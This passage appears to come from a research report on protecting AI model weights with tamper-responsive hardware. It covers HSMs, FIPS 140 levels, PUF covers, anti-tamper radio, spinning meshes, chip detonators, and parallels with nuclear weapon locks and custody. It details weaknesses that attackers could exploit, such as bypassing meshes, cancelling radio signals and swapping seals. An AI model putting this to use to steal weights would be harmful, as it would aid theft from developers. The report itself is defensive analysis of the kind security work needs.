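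The keys must also stay secret while the card is running. A flaw in the card's operating system could expose them without tripping the mesh. Smith and Weingart assumed that all of the card's rewritable software might behave as badly as possible, so they added circuits outside the processor's control that restrict which parts of memory each stage of the software can reach. A buyer still has to trust the manufacturer to build what it advertised. Smith and Weingart suggested opening and examining a sample of cards, then having the rest generate new keys after delivery.

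### What Level 4 adds to Level 3

The US and Canadian governments use the FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic modules, which has four levels of physical security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the certification programme together. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the current version takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012. For a module made of several chips, each level adds the following requirements to those of the level below.

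| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components, with ordinary protective coatings, in a production-grade enclosure |
| 2 | A covering that shows tampering and hides the inside from view; tamper-evident seals or pick-resistant locks on any doors and removable covers |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating that an intruder is likely to wreck the module by removing; vents that block undetected probing; erasure when someone opens a door, removable cover or maintenance access; protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage |
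| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and triggers immediate erasure; active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage; measures against deliberately induced faults |

Level 3 does not require a mesh. A module must respond when someone opens a cover, but it need not detect a hole cut through the wall beside the cover. A module potted solid, with no door or cover, need not detect intrusion at all. Level 3 relies on the coating or enclosure to make cutting through it slow and likely to destroy the module. A device can therefore fully meet the standard and never detect an intrusion, so the detection time in the race described above can be infinite.

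Level 4 also requires circuits that respond to abnormal temperature and voltage. At Level 3, the maker may instead have a laboratory show that such conditions do not compromise the module.

The first model of IBM's 4758 card received the world's first Level 4 certificate in November 1998, according to Smith, Perez and colleagues in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. IBM then introduced the Model 13, the same basic device with weaker tamper detection, which was certified at Level 3. The Model 13's certificate, reproduced by Cryptsoft, lists environmental protection as an extra because the first version of the standard did not require it at Level 3.

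The overall level can mislead a buyer because a certificate grades several areas separately. The Model 13 reached Level 4 in some areas, including the specification of the module and its interfaces, but only Level 3 overall. The 4770 is Level 4 overall, yet NIST's *Certificate #4558* marks "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable, a category that includes attempts to deduce a key from a chip's power consumption. Even Level 4 does not prove that a module can withstand a well-equipped state laboratory. Smith and Weingart wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists, and attackers have since defeated some certified devices.

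All certificates issued under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, were due to move to a "historical" list on 21 or 22 September 2026 (NIST's page gives both dates). The move does not imply a flaw in the modules, and NIST still supports buying and using them for existing systems. But a new project that requires an active certificate has fewer products to choose from. At the end of November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* included 181 modules awaiting a decision, among them both versions of the 4770, and its *IUT list* included another 226 in laboratory testing. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorizes cloud services for government use, advises agencies and suppliers affected by the backlog to choose between a historical module and one still under review, and to record the choice as a risk.

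In 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO/IEC 19790, the standard underlying FIPS 140-3. FIPS 140-3 still refers to the 2012 edition, so anyone claiming conformity to ISO/IEC 19790 should specify the edition.

### Locking up a set of weights

Suppose a developer keeps its two terabytes of weights on ordinary disks. It encrypts the weights with a data key, has an HSM encrypt the data key under the master key, and stores the encrypted data key beside the weights. To read the weights, a thief who takes the disks must also get the master key out of the HSM before the HSM erases it.

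To load the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the HSM with a request. Two authorized people each inspect the request and sign it with their own signing keys. The HSM checks both signatures, decrypts the data key, encrypts it again so that only the intended accelerator can read it, and sends it out. One bribed administrator can no longer release the weights, but two bribed administrators still can, as can two honest ones who approve a load onto a machine that someone has already altered.

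The 4770 partly supports this. IBM describes commands that several administrators must each sign with their own key. But ordinary users of the card authenticate with a token derived from a PIN, so a two-person rule for every release of a data key would probably need extra software. That software would have to run inside the HSM, because anyone who controls the server could bypass a rule enforced on the server. IBM's certification covers only the listed firmware, so a card with additional software would need a new validation.

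The HSM's protection also ends once it releases the data key. Erasing the master key later does not retrieve the data key or clear the weights from the accelerator. The developer can limit the damage by encrypting each copy of the file with a different data key, so that a key stolen from one server cannot decrypt the other copies.

Backup keys bring back some of the risk that the HSM was bought to remove. The usual compromise is to split the master key into shares using the cryptographer Adi Shamir's method, which the 4770 supports. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is another point on that line. Any two shares determine the line and reveal the key, while a single share is compatible with every possible key. To require three or more shares, the method uses a curve instead of a line.

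A developer might give five people one share each and require any three to rebuild the key. If each share has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief collects three is about 1 in 100,000. If each share also has a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing the key because three go missing is the same. A single backup copy would carry a 1% risk of theft and a 1% risk of loss. But a state that wants the key will identify the five holders and target all of them, so the thefts would not be independent, and the calculation is much more reliable for accidents than for theft.

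### When the module erases by mistake

An HSM has to erase its keys when it detects a possible intrusion, before it is clear whether the intrusion will succeed. Smith and Weingart considered false trips arguably inevitable, and named cold storage and a clumsy battery change as causes. IBM's 4770 erases its keys at −38 °C, give or take three degrees, so some cards will trip at −35 °C. The manual for the previous model, the 4769, allows shipping at temperatures down to −34 °C. If the same limit applies to the 4770, a card in a cold aircraft hold may be one degree from erasing its keys.

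IBM's designers looked for a way to revive a card after a false alarm had erased its secrets. Such a card has no secret left to prove that it hasn't been tampered with, so an attacker who has studied one can build a tampered card that matches it in every respect. The designers devised a procedure that wiped the card and allowed its new certificate to carry a warning, but the product's support team decided not to offer it, so the owner has to replace the card.

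Losing the master key can cost more than replacing the card. If the erased key was the only copy, every file encrypted under it is permanently unreadable. A developer whose copies of the weights all depend on that key would have to train the model again, which for GPT-4 would cost $78 million, according to the figure RAND cited. Assuming a 1% chance of a false trip each year, the expected loss is $780,000 a year, far more than the price of a second HSM.

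Storing the same master key in three HSMs at three sites would reduce the chance of losing all three in a year to one in a million, even if nobody replaced a failed one. This is safer than keeping a backup on paper or in a safe, because each HSM protects the key with its own mesh. However, an attacker would need to breach only one of the three. The extra copies also don't protect against a saboteur who can reach all three HSMs and deliberately trigger them to erase their keys.

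The one-in-a-million figure again holds only if the cards fail independently. But three cards bought together have batteries of the same age, and each card erases its keys when its battery falls below 2.4 volts.

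## Can an enclosure work without a battery, or guard a whole computer?

The mesh in a conventional hardware security module protects a plug-in card, and only while its battery lasts. Researchers have since built a cover that needs no battery and a radio system that monitors most of a running server, but neither design does both.

### Why the classic mesh stays small

The lines of a mesh must be too close together for a drill or probe to pass between them. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the envelope around an IBM module, which has lines on four layers and gaps of at most 0.3 mm on the most sensitive layer. Making the envelope takes specialized equipment, so a buyer may depend on a single supplier and has to trust that supplier.

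A bigger mesh is also harder to monitor. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, calculated that bypassing a 5 mm square patch of a 100 mm square mesh changes the mesh's electrical resistance by only 0.25%. Bypassing a patch of the same size in a mesh over a 45 by 76 cm server lid would change the resistance by about 0.007%, which ordinary temperature changes could hide. A designer can divide the mesh into many separately monitored lines, but each one adds connections that can fail.

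Heat is probably the worst problem with enclosing a powerful computer. An air duct would leave a hole in the mesh, so the heat has to escape through the mesh and the resin around it. Götte and Scheuermann estimated that 5 mm of heat-conducting resin over a chip 5 cm square adds 2 °C for every watt. If the chip can run 60 °C hotter than the surrounding air, it can give off only 30 watts. An ordinary heatsink and fan add about 0.1 °C per watt, which would raise the limit to 600 watts. The difficulty of removing heat is partly why HSMs are slow. One of the best commercial models makes 20,000 digital signatures a second, while a single core of a laptop processor makes 36,000.

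The battery-powered monitoring also complicates delivery, because cold or vibration can falsely trigger it in transit. According to Immler and colleagues, such modules typically travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs.

Cables must also pass through the mesh. IBM's card has only one, which exits between the folds, but a server has many more external connections.

### A cover that supplies its own key

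A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or object whose random manufacturing variations yield a key when a device measures them. The key exists only after the measurement, so while the power is off there is no stored key for a battery to preserve or a circuit to erase.

Immler and colleagues made a PUF out of the enclosure itself. Their 2018 version was an envelope that required a custom manufacturing process. The 2019 version is a cover made from ordinary flexible circuit board, which many factories can produce. It is 14 cm square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Sixteen transmitting electrodes cross sixteen receiving electrodes to form 256 zones, each with about 1,800 tiny overlaps between tracks. The capacitance of a zone (the charge it holds at a given voltage) varies slightly because no factory etches every track to exactly the same width.

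The circuit compares pairs of neighbouring zones to cancel variations that affect the whole board. The 256 zones give 128 differences. Immler and colleagues estimated that each difference contains about 5.5 bits of randomness, so the cover has 704 bits in theory, far more than a 256-bit key needs.

When someone switches the device on, a small processor under the cover checks for broken or touching tracks, measures the capacitances, derives the key and decrypts the stored data. The same electrodes then keep monitoring the cover, and if they detect an intrusion, the device erases the decrypted data from its working memory. The cover therefore replaces the battery only while the device is off. A running device must still erase its data before an attacker can read it, as an ordinary HSM must.

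Deriving the same key every time is difficult because temperature and electrical noise alter the measurements. When the factory first derives the key, the device stores "helper data" alongside the encrypted files, which lets it correct small errors later but should not reveal the key. However, a drill also causes errors, and the correction may repair those too.

Suppose the device can correct up to 10 wrong values out of 128. A hot day makes six values wrong, and drilling a small hole makes eight others wrong. Together, these 14 errors prevent the device from recovering the key. On a mild day, the device corrects the eight errors from the hole and starts normally, so the drilling goes undetected. Lowering the limit to seven would catch the hole, but it would leave a margin of only one value on a hot day. An attacker who has taken the device away can also keep it at a mild temperature.

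The number of values that a hole destroys also matters because an attacker who manages to measure the rest of the cover only has to guess the missing ones. Eight missing values of 5.5 bits each have 2⁴⁴ possible combinations, which one computer testing a billion a second would exhaust in about five hours.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* addresses this with a wiretap code, a method from communications theory that lets a receiver with a clear signal read a message while an eavesdropper with a noisier signal learns almost nothing. An intact cover gives the clear signal, and a drilled cover gives the noisy one. In simulation, the code achieved 100 bits of security from a secret with 240 bits of randomness, and a search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities is far out of reach. The result depends on how well the simulation represents a real drilled cover.

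The 2019 cover is designed to detect holes at least 300 micrometres across. The tracks and the gaps between them are each 100 micrometres wide, so a 300-micrometre hole can't miss the tracks. Drills as thin as 100 micrometres are easy to buy, but Immler and colleagues argued that such small holes are of little practical use because thin drills are also short. By their rule of thumb, a 300-micrometre drill reaches at most 4.5 mm, and the cover's outer surface is 7.4 mm above the circuit board. They considered only attackers who go through the mesh, reasoning that removing the cover would wreck it. Their evidence includes measurements of 115 covers, environmental tests and some physical attacks of their own. They aimed for protection comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2.

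Ageing is still a problem. A doctoral researcher working on these enclosures listed ageing and sensitivity to the environment among the drawbacks that need additional measures in *Physical unclonable functions* (2019), a talk hosted by the Chaos Computer Club. If a cover drifts too far from its original values, the owner loses the key, as in a false trip.

Enlarging the cover would also be expensive. Immler and colleagues warned that fine tracks over a large area produce more broken and touching lines, and a cover must have none at assembly. A server lid of 45 by 76 cm has about 17 times the area of their cover. If 95% of the small covers were free of defects and defects occurred at random, only about 41% of the large ones would be defect-free. Heat also remains a problem, because there is room for a heatsink under the cover but no opening for air.

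### Radio waves inside a server case

Radio waves bounce around inside a metal case, so a signal from one antenna reaches another by many paths. The arriving waves reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others. A new object in the case changes this pattern by disturbing some of the paths. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses this effect to detect tampering. The system records a reference pattern while the machine is in trusted hands, then keeps measuring and raises an alarm if the pattern changes by more than a set threshold.

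If *a* is the signal strength in the reference at one frequency and *b* is the strength now, the system calculates the change as

1 − 2*ab* ÷ (*a*² + *b*²).

The result is 0 if the strengths are equal, 0.2 if one is double the other, and close to 1 if they are very different. Because it depends only on the ratio, the same percentage change counts equally whether the signal at that frequency is weak or strong. The system averages the result over 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz.

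To test it, Staat and colleagues had a robot lower metal needles through ready-made holes in a lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. Detection was harder in a real server, because starting the fans shifted the readings in steps, and changes in processor load made them rise and fall as the processor temperature varied by more than 20 °C. The researchers therefore took 300 readings of normal operation and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most.

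They then probed the running server for ten days with a 1 mm needle, inserted 40 mm deep, while the load alternated between idle and full. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes without a false alarm. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 holes.

These figures make the system look better than it would be in service. The 117 holes were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well, but a needle could enter through 170. There were no false alarms because the researchers set the threshold after the test, just high enough to exclude every normal reading. An operator would have to set it in advance. Ten days is also a short trial for a system that erases keys. A server that wiped its keys by mistake once a month, on average, would have about a 72% chance of running for ten days without a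 mistaken wipe.

The system may also be too slow. One reading took a quarter of a second, and the system averaged ten of them. If it needs ten fresh readings to notice an intrusion, it takes 2.5 seconds, or about 7 seconds with the cheap radios. An attacker who needs one second to reach the key, as in the earlier HSM example, would get there before the system noticed. Staat and colleagues had not tried to make the system fast and expected further engineering to speed it up.

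The system has blind spots close to the walls of the case, and the server's main circuit board sits near the bottom wall. Staat and colleagues tested only fully metallic needles and suggested that probes made mostly of materials transparent to radio waves need careful study. The system still needs a battery, because someone could alter the machine while the power was off, so the device has to treat any loss of power as tampering.

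Repairs are easier than with a potted HSM, since a technician can open the case, replace a part, close it and record a new reference. But if the technician has also added an implant, the new reference will include it, and the system will treat it as normal.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that deals with the fans and a more capable attacker. The researchers put a panel of 64 small reflectors inside a desktop computer. Software can switch each reflector between two states to change how radio waves travel through the case. The researchers also wanted to use less of the radio spectrum, since a signal 7 GHz wide may break rules on frequency use. With the full 7 GHz, the system detected a 0.3 mm needle at all 250 test positions. In one test with a 20 MHz band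 and the reflectors in a fixed setting, it missed the needle at 77% of the positions.

A running fan made the narrow-band version almost useless until the researchers searched for a reflector setting that kept the fan's effect on the signal small.

| Reflector setting | Fan when threshold was set | Fan during test | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
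| Random | Off | On | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77% |
| Optimized | Off | On | 2.4% | 20% |
| Optimized | On | On | 0% | 23% |

The 2.4% false alarm rate is per reading. At one reading a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 42 seconds, so an operator could use only the version in the last row, which still misses nearly a quarter of the needles.

The more capable attacker, who has studied a copy of the computer and knows how his probe will change the signal, could transmit a second signal that cancels the change. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated this using their measurements and found that the cancellation worked well if the attacker knew the reflector setting. If the setting was secret and he had to use an average over many settings, the system usually detected him. With a band 320 MHz wide, he escaped detection less than 10% of the time. However, this defence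 relies on random settings, which conflicts with the fix for the fan, because that needs a carefully chosen one. The researchers suggested finding many good settings and switching between them at random, but left that for later work.

### Spinning a coarse mesh

Götte and Scheuermann's inertial HSM spins its security mesh instead of relying on fine wiring. A conventional mesh needs fine wiring because an attacker can work on it slowly with thin tools. When the mesh is spinning at 1,000 revolutions per minute, the attacker can't hold a tool against one spot, so even a coarse mesh made from cheap circuit boards is very hard to bypass.

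An attacker could try to stop the rotation first. The spinning part carries an accelerometer to detect this, a sensor that measures the acceleration caused by the rotation. The acceleration is *ω*²*r*, where *ω* is the speed of rotation in radians per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 cm from the axis, it is about 110 times gravity. Halving the speed cuts it to a quarter, a drop that a commercial accelerometer can detect.

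The attacker also cannot spin along with the mesh, because Götte and Scheuermann took 20 times gravity as roughly the most a person can stand for more than a moment. The attacker would instead need a remote-controlled tool that could rotate with the mesh and do delicate electrical work while spinning. To stay over a 5 mm spot for ten seconds, the tool would have to match the mesh's speed to within about 50 parts per million. Götte and Scheuermann judged this infeasible, given how much skill ordinary soldering takes, but their judgement dates from 2022 and nobody tested it on the prototype.

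The mesh and its monitoring circuit spin around a stationary computer, which gets its power and data through a hollow shaft. The mesh can have long gaps as long as it sweeps past every part of the computer on each turn. A turn takes 60 milliseconds, so the mesh would soon hit a probe pushed through a gap. Air can flow through the gaps, which removes the 30-watt limit and allows an ordinary heatsink. Götte and Scheuermann expected the design to provide ten to a hundred times the computing power of a conventional HSM.

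The prototype has room for one or two Raspberry Pis, computers about the size of a bank card. A hobby drone motor drives it, a lamp shining on solar cells powers the spinning circuit, and an infrared link carries the data. The prototype vibrated but ran at more than 1,000 revolutions per minute when clamped to a workbench, and the accelerometer readings closely matched the calculated values.

The shaft is the weakest point because the mesh moves slowly near the axis and the shaft passes through an opening. Götte and Scheuermann proposed adding a second, independently spinning disc inside to narrow the attacker's path, but the prototype does not have one. The spinning mesh also does not protect against software attacks or measurements of the computer's electromagnetic emissions, although a larger enclosure keeps the attacker's instruments further away.

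The inertial HSM makes the battery problem worse. Götte and Scheuermann estimated that the motor would use 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would last ten hours, and a 48-hour courier delivery would need the equivalent of five to ten such batteries. They were less worried about shocks, because even a severe earthquake accelerates the ground far less than the roughly 110 times gravity that the accelerometer normally measures. Worn bearings are a more likely cause of failure, but staff could stop the machine and replace them without cutting through potting. A technician would first need a digitally signed permit from the operator to stop that particular machine during a set period. The owner might also require independent witnesses, since the machine is unprotected while stopped.

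### Destroying the chip

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, proposes a low-cost tamper response for AI accelerators. A small commercial detonator that costs about $9 and is built into the cooling assembly would shatter the chip. The design has no enclosure or sensor of its own, so a separate sensor has to detect the intrusion, and an attacker who gets past that sensor would not set off the detonator.

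The talk argued that destroying the chip gives a stronger guarantee than zeroization against an adversary with unlimited time to study it. It also proposed fitting the sensor and charge at the factory, so the chip could respond to tampering during shipment.

The tests do not support the talk's claim of reliability. In eight trials on an older Nvidia accelerator, the P100, the explosives destroyed the chip four times. Two of those successes used other explosives, so the detonators themselves succeeded in two of six trials. Each trial used a different arrangement, so even the best arrangement has only one success. The results also cover only what happened to the chip, not whether anyone could still recover data from its memory.

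A false trip would be far more serious than in an HSM, because it would destroy an expensive processor and might injure a technician. The BSides Las Vegas talk listed permits, staff training, safe containment and transport approval as unresolved, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the approach as ready for immediate use.

### How the designs compare

The people who built these designs also carried out the attacks on them, and the 2025 radio study shares authors with the first one. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues mention a separate team that later tested a similar radio system in a computer case, which gives some support to the principle but was not an attempt to break their design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Immler co-authored, still lists robust protection against well-resourced attackers,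 potentially including states, as an open challenge.

| Design | Guarded volume | Power need | Cooling | Attacks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUF cover | A circuit board under a 14 × 14 cm cover | None while off; continuous monitoring while running | Heatsink under the cover, no airflow through it | None reported by the designers |
| Anti-tamper radio | Most of a 45 × 76 × 9 cm server, with blind spots | Continuous, with a backup battery | The server's own fans, which disturb the readings | None reported by the designers; separate test of a similar system |
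| Inertial HSM | One or two Raspberry Pis | Continuous, about 10 W for the motor (estimate) | Outside air through gaps in the mesh | None reported by the designers |
| BSides 2025 design | None of its own; destroys one accelerator chip | Depends on the separate sensor and trigger | Modified heatsink, cooling performance not reported | None reported by the designers |

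## How are nuclear weapons and their components protected against tampering?

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons it had sent to bases abroad. Much of the record is classified. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) is an insider's history of the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, but the public copy has passages missing, and Stevens also wrote a classified version.

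Stevens distinguished physical security, which keeps an adversary from getting hold of a weapon, from use control, which keeps the adversary from detonating it if physical security fails.

### How the coded lock came about

The first American bombs needed no lock because the military did not hold all the parts. The nuclear material came in a removable capsule, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the capsules until a crew needed them. From 1957, weapons entered the stockpile with the nuclear material permanently inside the explosive. This design used the material more efficiently, but anyone who had the weapon now had the nuclear material too.

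In 1960 the United States began placing more nuclear weapons in Europe, some for use by allied aircraft. Members of Congress who visited that December doubted that the Americans really had custody of them. By one later account, they found a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single young American sentry beside it. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off, but Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist travelling with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

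Sandia engineers had already shown Agnew a better solution, a switch inside the weapon that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. They wanted it to prevent accidents with demolition charges, and Agnew saw that it could also keep a weapon locked until Washington released the code. The switch became the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that blocks a weapon's arming circuits.

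Some official studies in 1961 recommended no hardware, on the view that guards and procedures were enough. But in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the US weapons supporting NATO, with $23 million of extra funding. The early units had unreliable batteries and chargers. Stevens recalled that some officers resented civilians for forcing the hardware on them.

### Guessing the code and going around the lock

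An intruder can attack a permissive action link (PAL) by finding the code or by bypassing the lock. Unofficial public accounts describe four-digit codes on early models, six-digit codes on later ones and 12-digit codes on the latest model they cover. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so someone trying one every ten seconds would try them all in under 28 hours. Later models therefore disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. If the limit were five tries (the real number is not public), a guesser would have a 1 in 2,000 chance against a four-digit code and 1 in 200,000 against a six-digit code.

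Even a long code gives no protection if everyone knows it. According to a well-known story, the code for American missile silos was once eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that the story confuses permissive action links (PALs) with other "use control systems". Land-based missiles have a coded launch control system that is separate from PALs.

Sandia also paid people to attack its own locks, which it called blackhatting. The National Security Agency spent about two weeks trying to pick the code of a prototype switch and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the division that had designed the switch, wasn't satisfied and found a way. Stevens concluded that an attacker's deep knowledge of the technology may matter more than independence from the designer. Buyers of tamper-responsive AI hardware should read test reports with this in mind, since a failed attack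 by a famous outside team may only mean that the team did not know the device well enough.

Preventing bypass was the harder problem, because someone who can reach the wiring on both sides of a simple switch can connect around it. In his order, Kennedy asked the laboratories for mechanisms that would make a weapon destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the switch. Sandia took over this work in 1963 and hired two outside firms to attack the candidate designs. The engineers had no specification, because nobody had defined the threats or the right response to them. Sandia finished development in 1965 and shelved the technology until a customer wanted it.

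Later nuclear weapons had features that could disable them. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Department of Defense manual, lists "active protection systems", which may detect tampering with a warhead and disable critical parts of it. It also lists command disablement, in which authorized people disable the warhead themselves. According to unofficial accounts, a weapon disabled this way has to go back to the factory before it can work again.

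Neither Stevens nor the manual states how long these protections should delay an intruder. The manual describes PALs as devices that "delay" an unauthorized detonation, and Stevens defined command disablement as making parts inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat". If an official number of hours or days exists, it is presumably classified. Outsiders also can't test the public claims about how well the protections work. In 1976, an admiral told Congress only that PALs reduce the probability of an unauthorized detonation. A public history from 1987 went much further, reporting a belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate one of the newer weapons without the code.

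### What a thief is left with

Disablement is meant to leave an unauthorized person with something unusable. It suits a weapon because the thief needs that particular object to work. The nuclear material inside is still dangerous, so the owner has to recover it, but the owner knows it is missing and can search while the thief is unable to use the weapon. If the thief would need a month to replace the disabled parts and the search takes a week, the owner recovers the weapon before it can be used.

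Unlike disabling a warhead, disabling an accelerator is useless once an intruder has read and copied the plaintext weights, because the thief no longer needs the machine and recovering it a week later achieves nothing. If the key is gone before then, the thief has only encrypted weights. These are less useful than a disabled warhead, which a workshop might be able to repair.

Before nuclear weapons had built-in disablement, armies planned to blow them up to keep an enemy from capturing them. Troops in Europe trained to fire explosive charges fastened to the outside of every weapon at a site, with burning as a last resort. Stevens admired the efficiency of these drills but was astonished when he considered the damage a real demolition would do to everything nearby. Los Alamos had found in 1960 that, with some bomb designs, an explosion in one weapon could affect its neighbours and raise the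 risk of a nuclear detonation. In 1964 the Army worried about destroying whole storage sites at once. Sandia offered a firing system with delays between weapons, but nobody accepted it.

People will hesitate to use tamper responses, such as small explosive charges on AI chips, that harm their surroundings. Erasing a key injures nobody, so an owner can let it happen automatically.

### Safety devices are a separate system

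PALs are separate from the devices that prevent accidental detonation, though people often confuse the two. A *strong link* is a switch that keeps power away from the detonators unless it receives a distinctive signal that a crash, fire or lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. A *weak link* is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and it fails permanently in abnormal conditions such as a fire. It should fail before the heat can damage the strong link, so that the weapon can't detonate.

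Neither device is designed to stop a person who understands the weapon. The signal for a strong link usually isn't secret, because it only has to differ from any signal an accident might produce.

Engineers can set a numerical target for accidents, and Stevens gave one of no more than a one in a million chance of a nuclear detonation per exposure to an accident. He wrote that nobody can meaningfully do the same for use control, because the risk depends on who is attacking and how. The same caution applies to AI hardware. A maker can measure how often a tamper sensor trips by accident, but the owner can learn very little from a low rate of accidental failure about how well the hardware would resist an intruder who deliberately causes the specific failure he needs.

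PALs and safety devices both work as open switches on the way to the detonators. Combining them would be cheaper, but Sandia refused and kept them separate in both the hardware and its organization. The switches have to close at different times. A PAL should close soon after authorization arrives, so that the weapon is ready, but a safety switch should close as late as possible, when the weapon is already committed to its target.

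Operational needs can undo this protection. Old F-4 aircraft lacked the equipment to send the safety signal to a newer bomb in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it when they entered the PAL code, but the Air Force chose to bypass the safety switch at loading. Armed F-4s therefore stood on alert in peacetime with one of the bomb's two safety features disabled.

The Department of Defense manual calls use control and safety "inseparable", meaning that reviewers have to check whether a use-control design makes the weapon less safe. Sandia's separate switches are compatible with this requirement.

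### Containers, seals and custody

A warhead spends most of its life in storage or transit, where protection depends on containers and people. The container carries a seal and a tag that uniquely identifies it. In its documentation of a 2022 exercise, the University of Hamburg described the chain of custody as a continuous record of the location and state of a warhead and its components until their final disposition.

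Under the two-person rule, US forces do not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two authorized people must be present, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Some early combination locks also required two people, each of whom knew half the code.

Physical separation continued after weapons stopped using removable capsules. DoD describes removing critical components from some weapons or launch systems and storing them securely elsewhere until an order to use the weapon arrives. For weapons assigned to NATO allies, an American unit keeps custody until it has a valid order through both the American and NATO chains of command. Armed guards provide further protection in all these arrangements.

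### What the UK-Norway exercises found

Governments keep the details of warhead storage secret. Exercises on disarmament inspection are more open, because they are meant to work out how one state could convince another that it has dismantled a warhead. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes exercises held in Norway in 2008 and 2009. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the bomb's core.

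At each stage of the dismantlement, the hosts presented the core in a different sealed container. The inspectors relied on tags, seals, photographs of both, and closed-circuit cameras. The core stayed in a secured store overnight. The inspectors also swept the rooms with gamma and neutron detectors, then checked every person and object entering or leaving, except the sealed containers. These checks were slow, but they could reveal nuclear material leaving by another route. Model weights emit no radiation, and no detector at the door can show whether a drive in someone's pocket contains a copy.

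The host supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff applied the seals while the inspectors watched. The teams did not practise checking whether this equipment was genuine, so a dishonest host could have supplied seals that were easy to open.

The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) described a third exercise, in December 2010, that addressed this problem. Britain was the host this time, at one of its own nuclear weapons sites, with instructions to put security first and be reactive. The hosts presented seals of an agreed type, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. The inspectors took one set away and took it apart. The hosts carried the other set in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight until the seals were on the container.

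Random selection can make cheating risky. If half of 20 seals were doctored and the inspectors took four at random for analysis, they would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one doctored seal. If only one were doctored, the chance would be 20%. In either case, the analysis would still have to recognize the doctored seal.

The random selection went well, but both sides lost sight of the bag at points between the selection and the sealing. A host could have swapped the seals then without being detected, however carefully the inspectors examined the other set.

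Ordinary working conditions seem to have caused much of the trouble. Citing explosive and radiation safety, the hosts allowed four inspectors at a time into the building for at most 75 minutes. Changing into protective clothing took up a significant part of that time, because the two sides had never agreed whether "the facility" meant the room or the whole building. The escorts found the sealing hard to manage. The teams also ran out of time to discuss who would control the seal reader and its data.

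The hosts refused to tell the inspectors how the container was built, because its construction was part of the weapon's protection. The inspectors wanted to know so they could judge how the container would affect radiation measurements, but without this information they also couldn't be sure that the seal covered the only way in. Buyers of accelerators are in a similar position when the maker keeps the design of the package and its firmware secret.

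The UK-Norway Initiative's exercise used a mock facility and two friendly governments, so it shows where procedures fail but not how well they would resist real cheating. The initiative concluded that cooperation and a proactive host make inspection easier and increase confidence in it. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes an exercise in which two nuclear-armed states negotiated the custody equipment. Participants in a later walkthrough by the IPNDV, an international partnership on disarmament verification, judged that existing tags, seals and inspection procedures offer a path forward despite tough challenges. They only talked through the steps, which is a much weaker test than physically taking seals through a secure building.

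### A warhead and a set of weights

Most of the conditions that make warheads easier to protect are missing in a data center.

| Feature | Warhead in storage | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | A few thousand in the US stockpile, each accounted for | Many working copies of one model, spread over thousands of accelerators; one copy is enough for a thief |
| Frequency of access | Rare and planned | Frequent repairs and replacements |
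| Heat | Little, so the container can stay closed | Around a kilowatt per accelerator, which needs constant cooling |
| Connections | None needed to the outside | Power, cooling and fast data links, all the time |
| Guard force | Armed military or government guards | Usually private security staff |
| Is loss noticed? | Yes, at the next count if not before | Perhaps never, because the original stays in place |

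Frequent access weakens a custody system designed for warheads more than anything else. In one exercise, participants lost track of the seals once, even though there were only a handful and a full team of escorts was present. A data center that replaces parts every day would need its custody procedure to work thousands of times a year, even when staff are tired and a technician may have been bribed. Opening the hardware less often would help more than better paperwork. For example, staff could leave failed accelerators in place until a scheduled visit.

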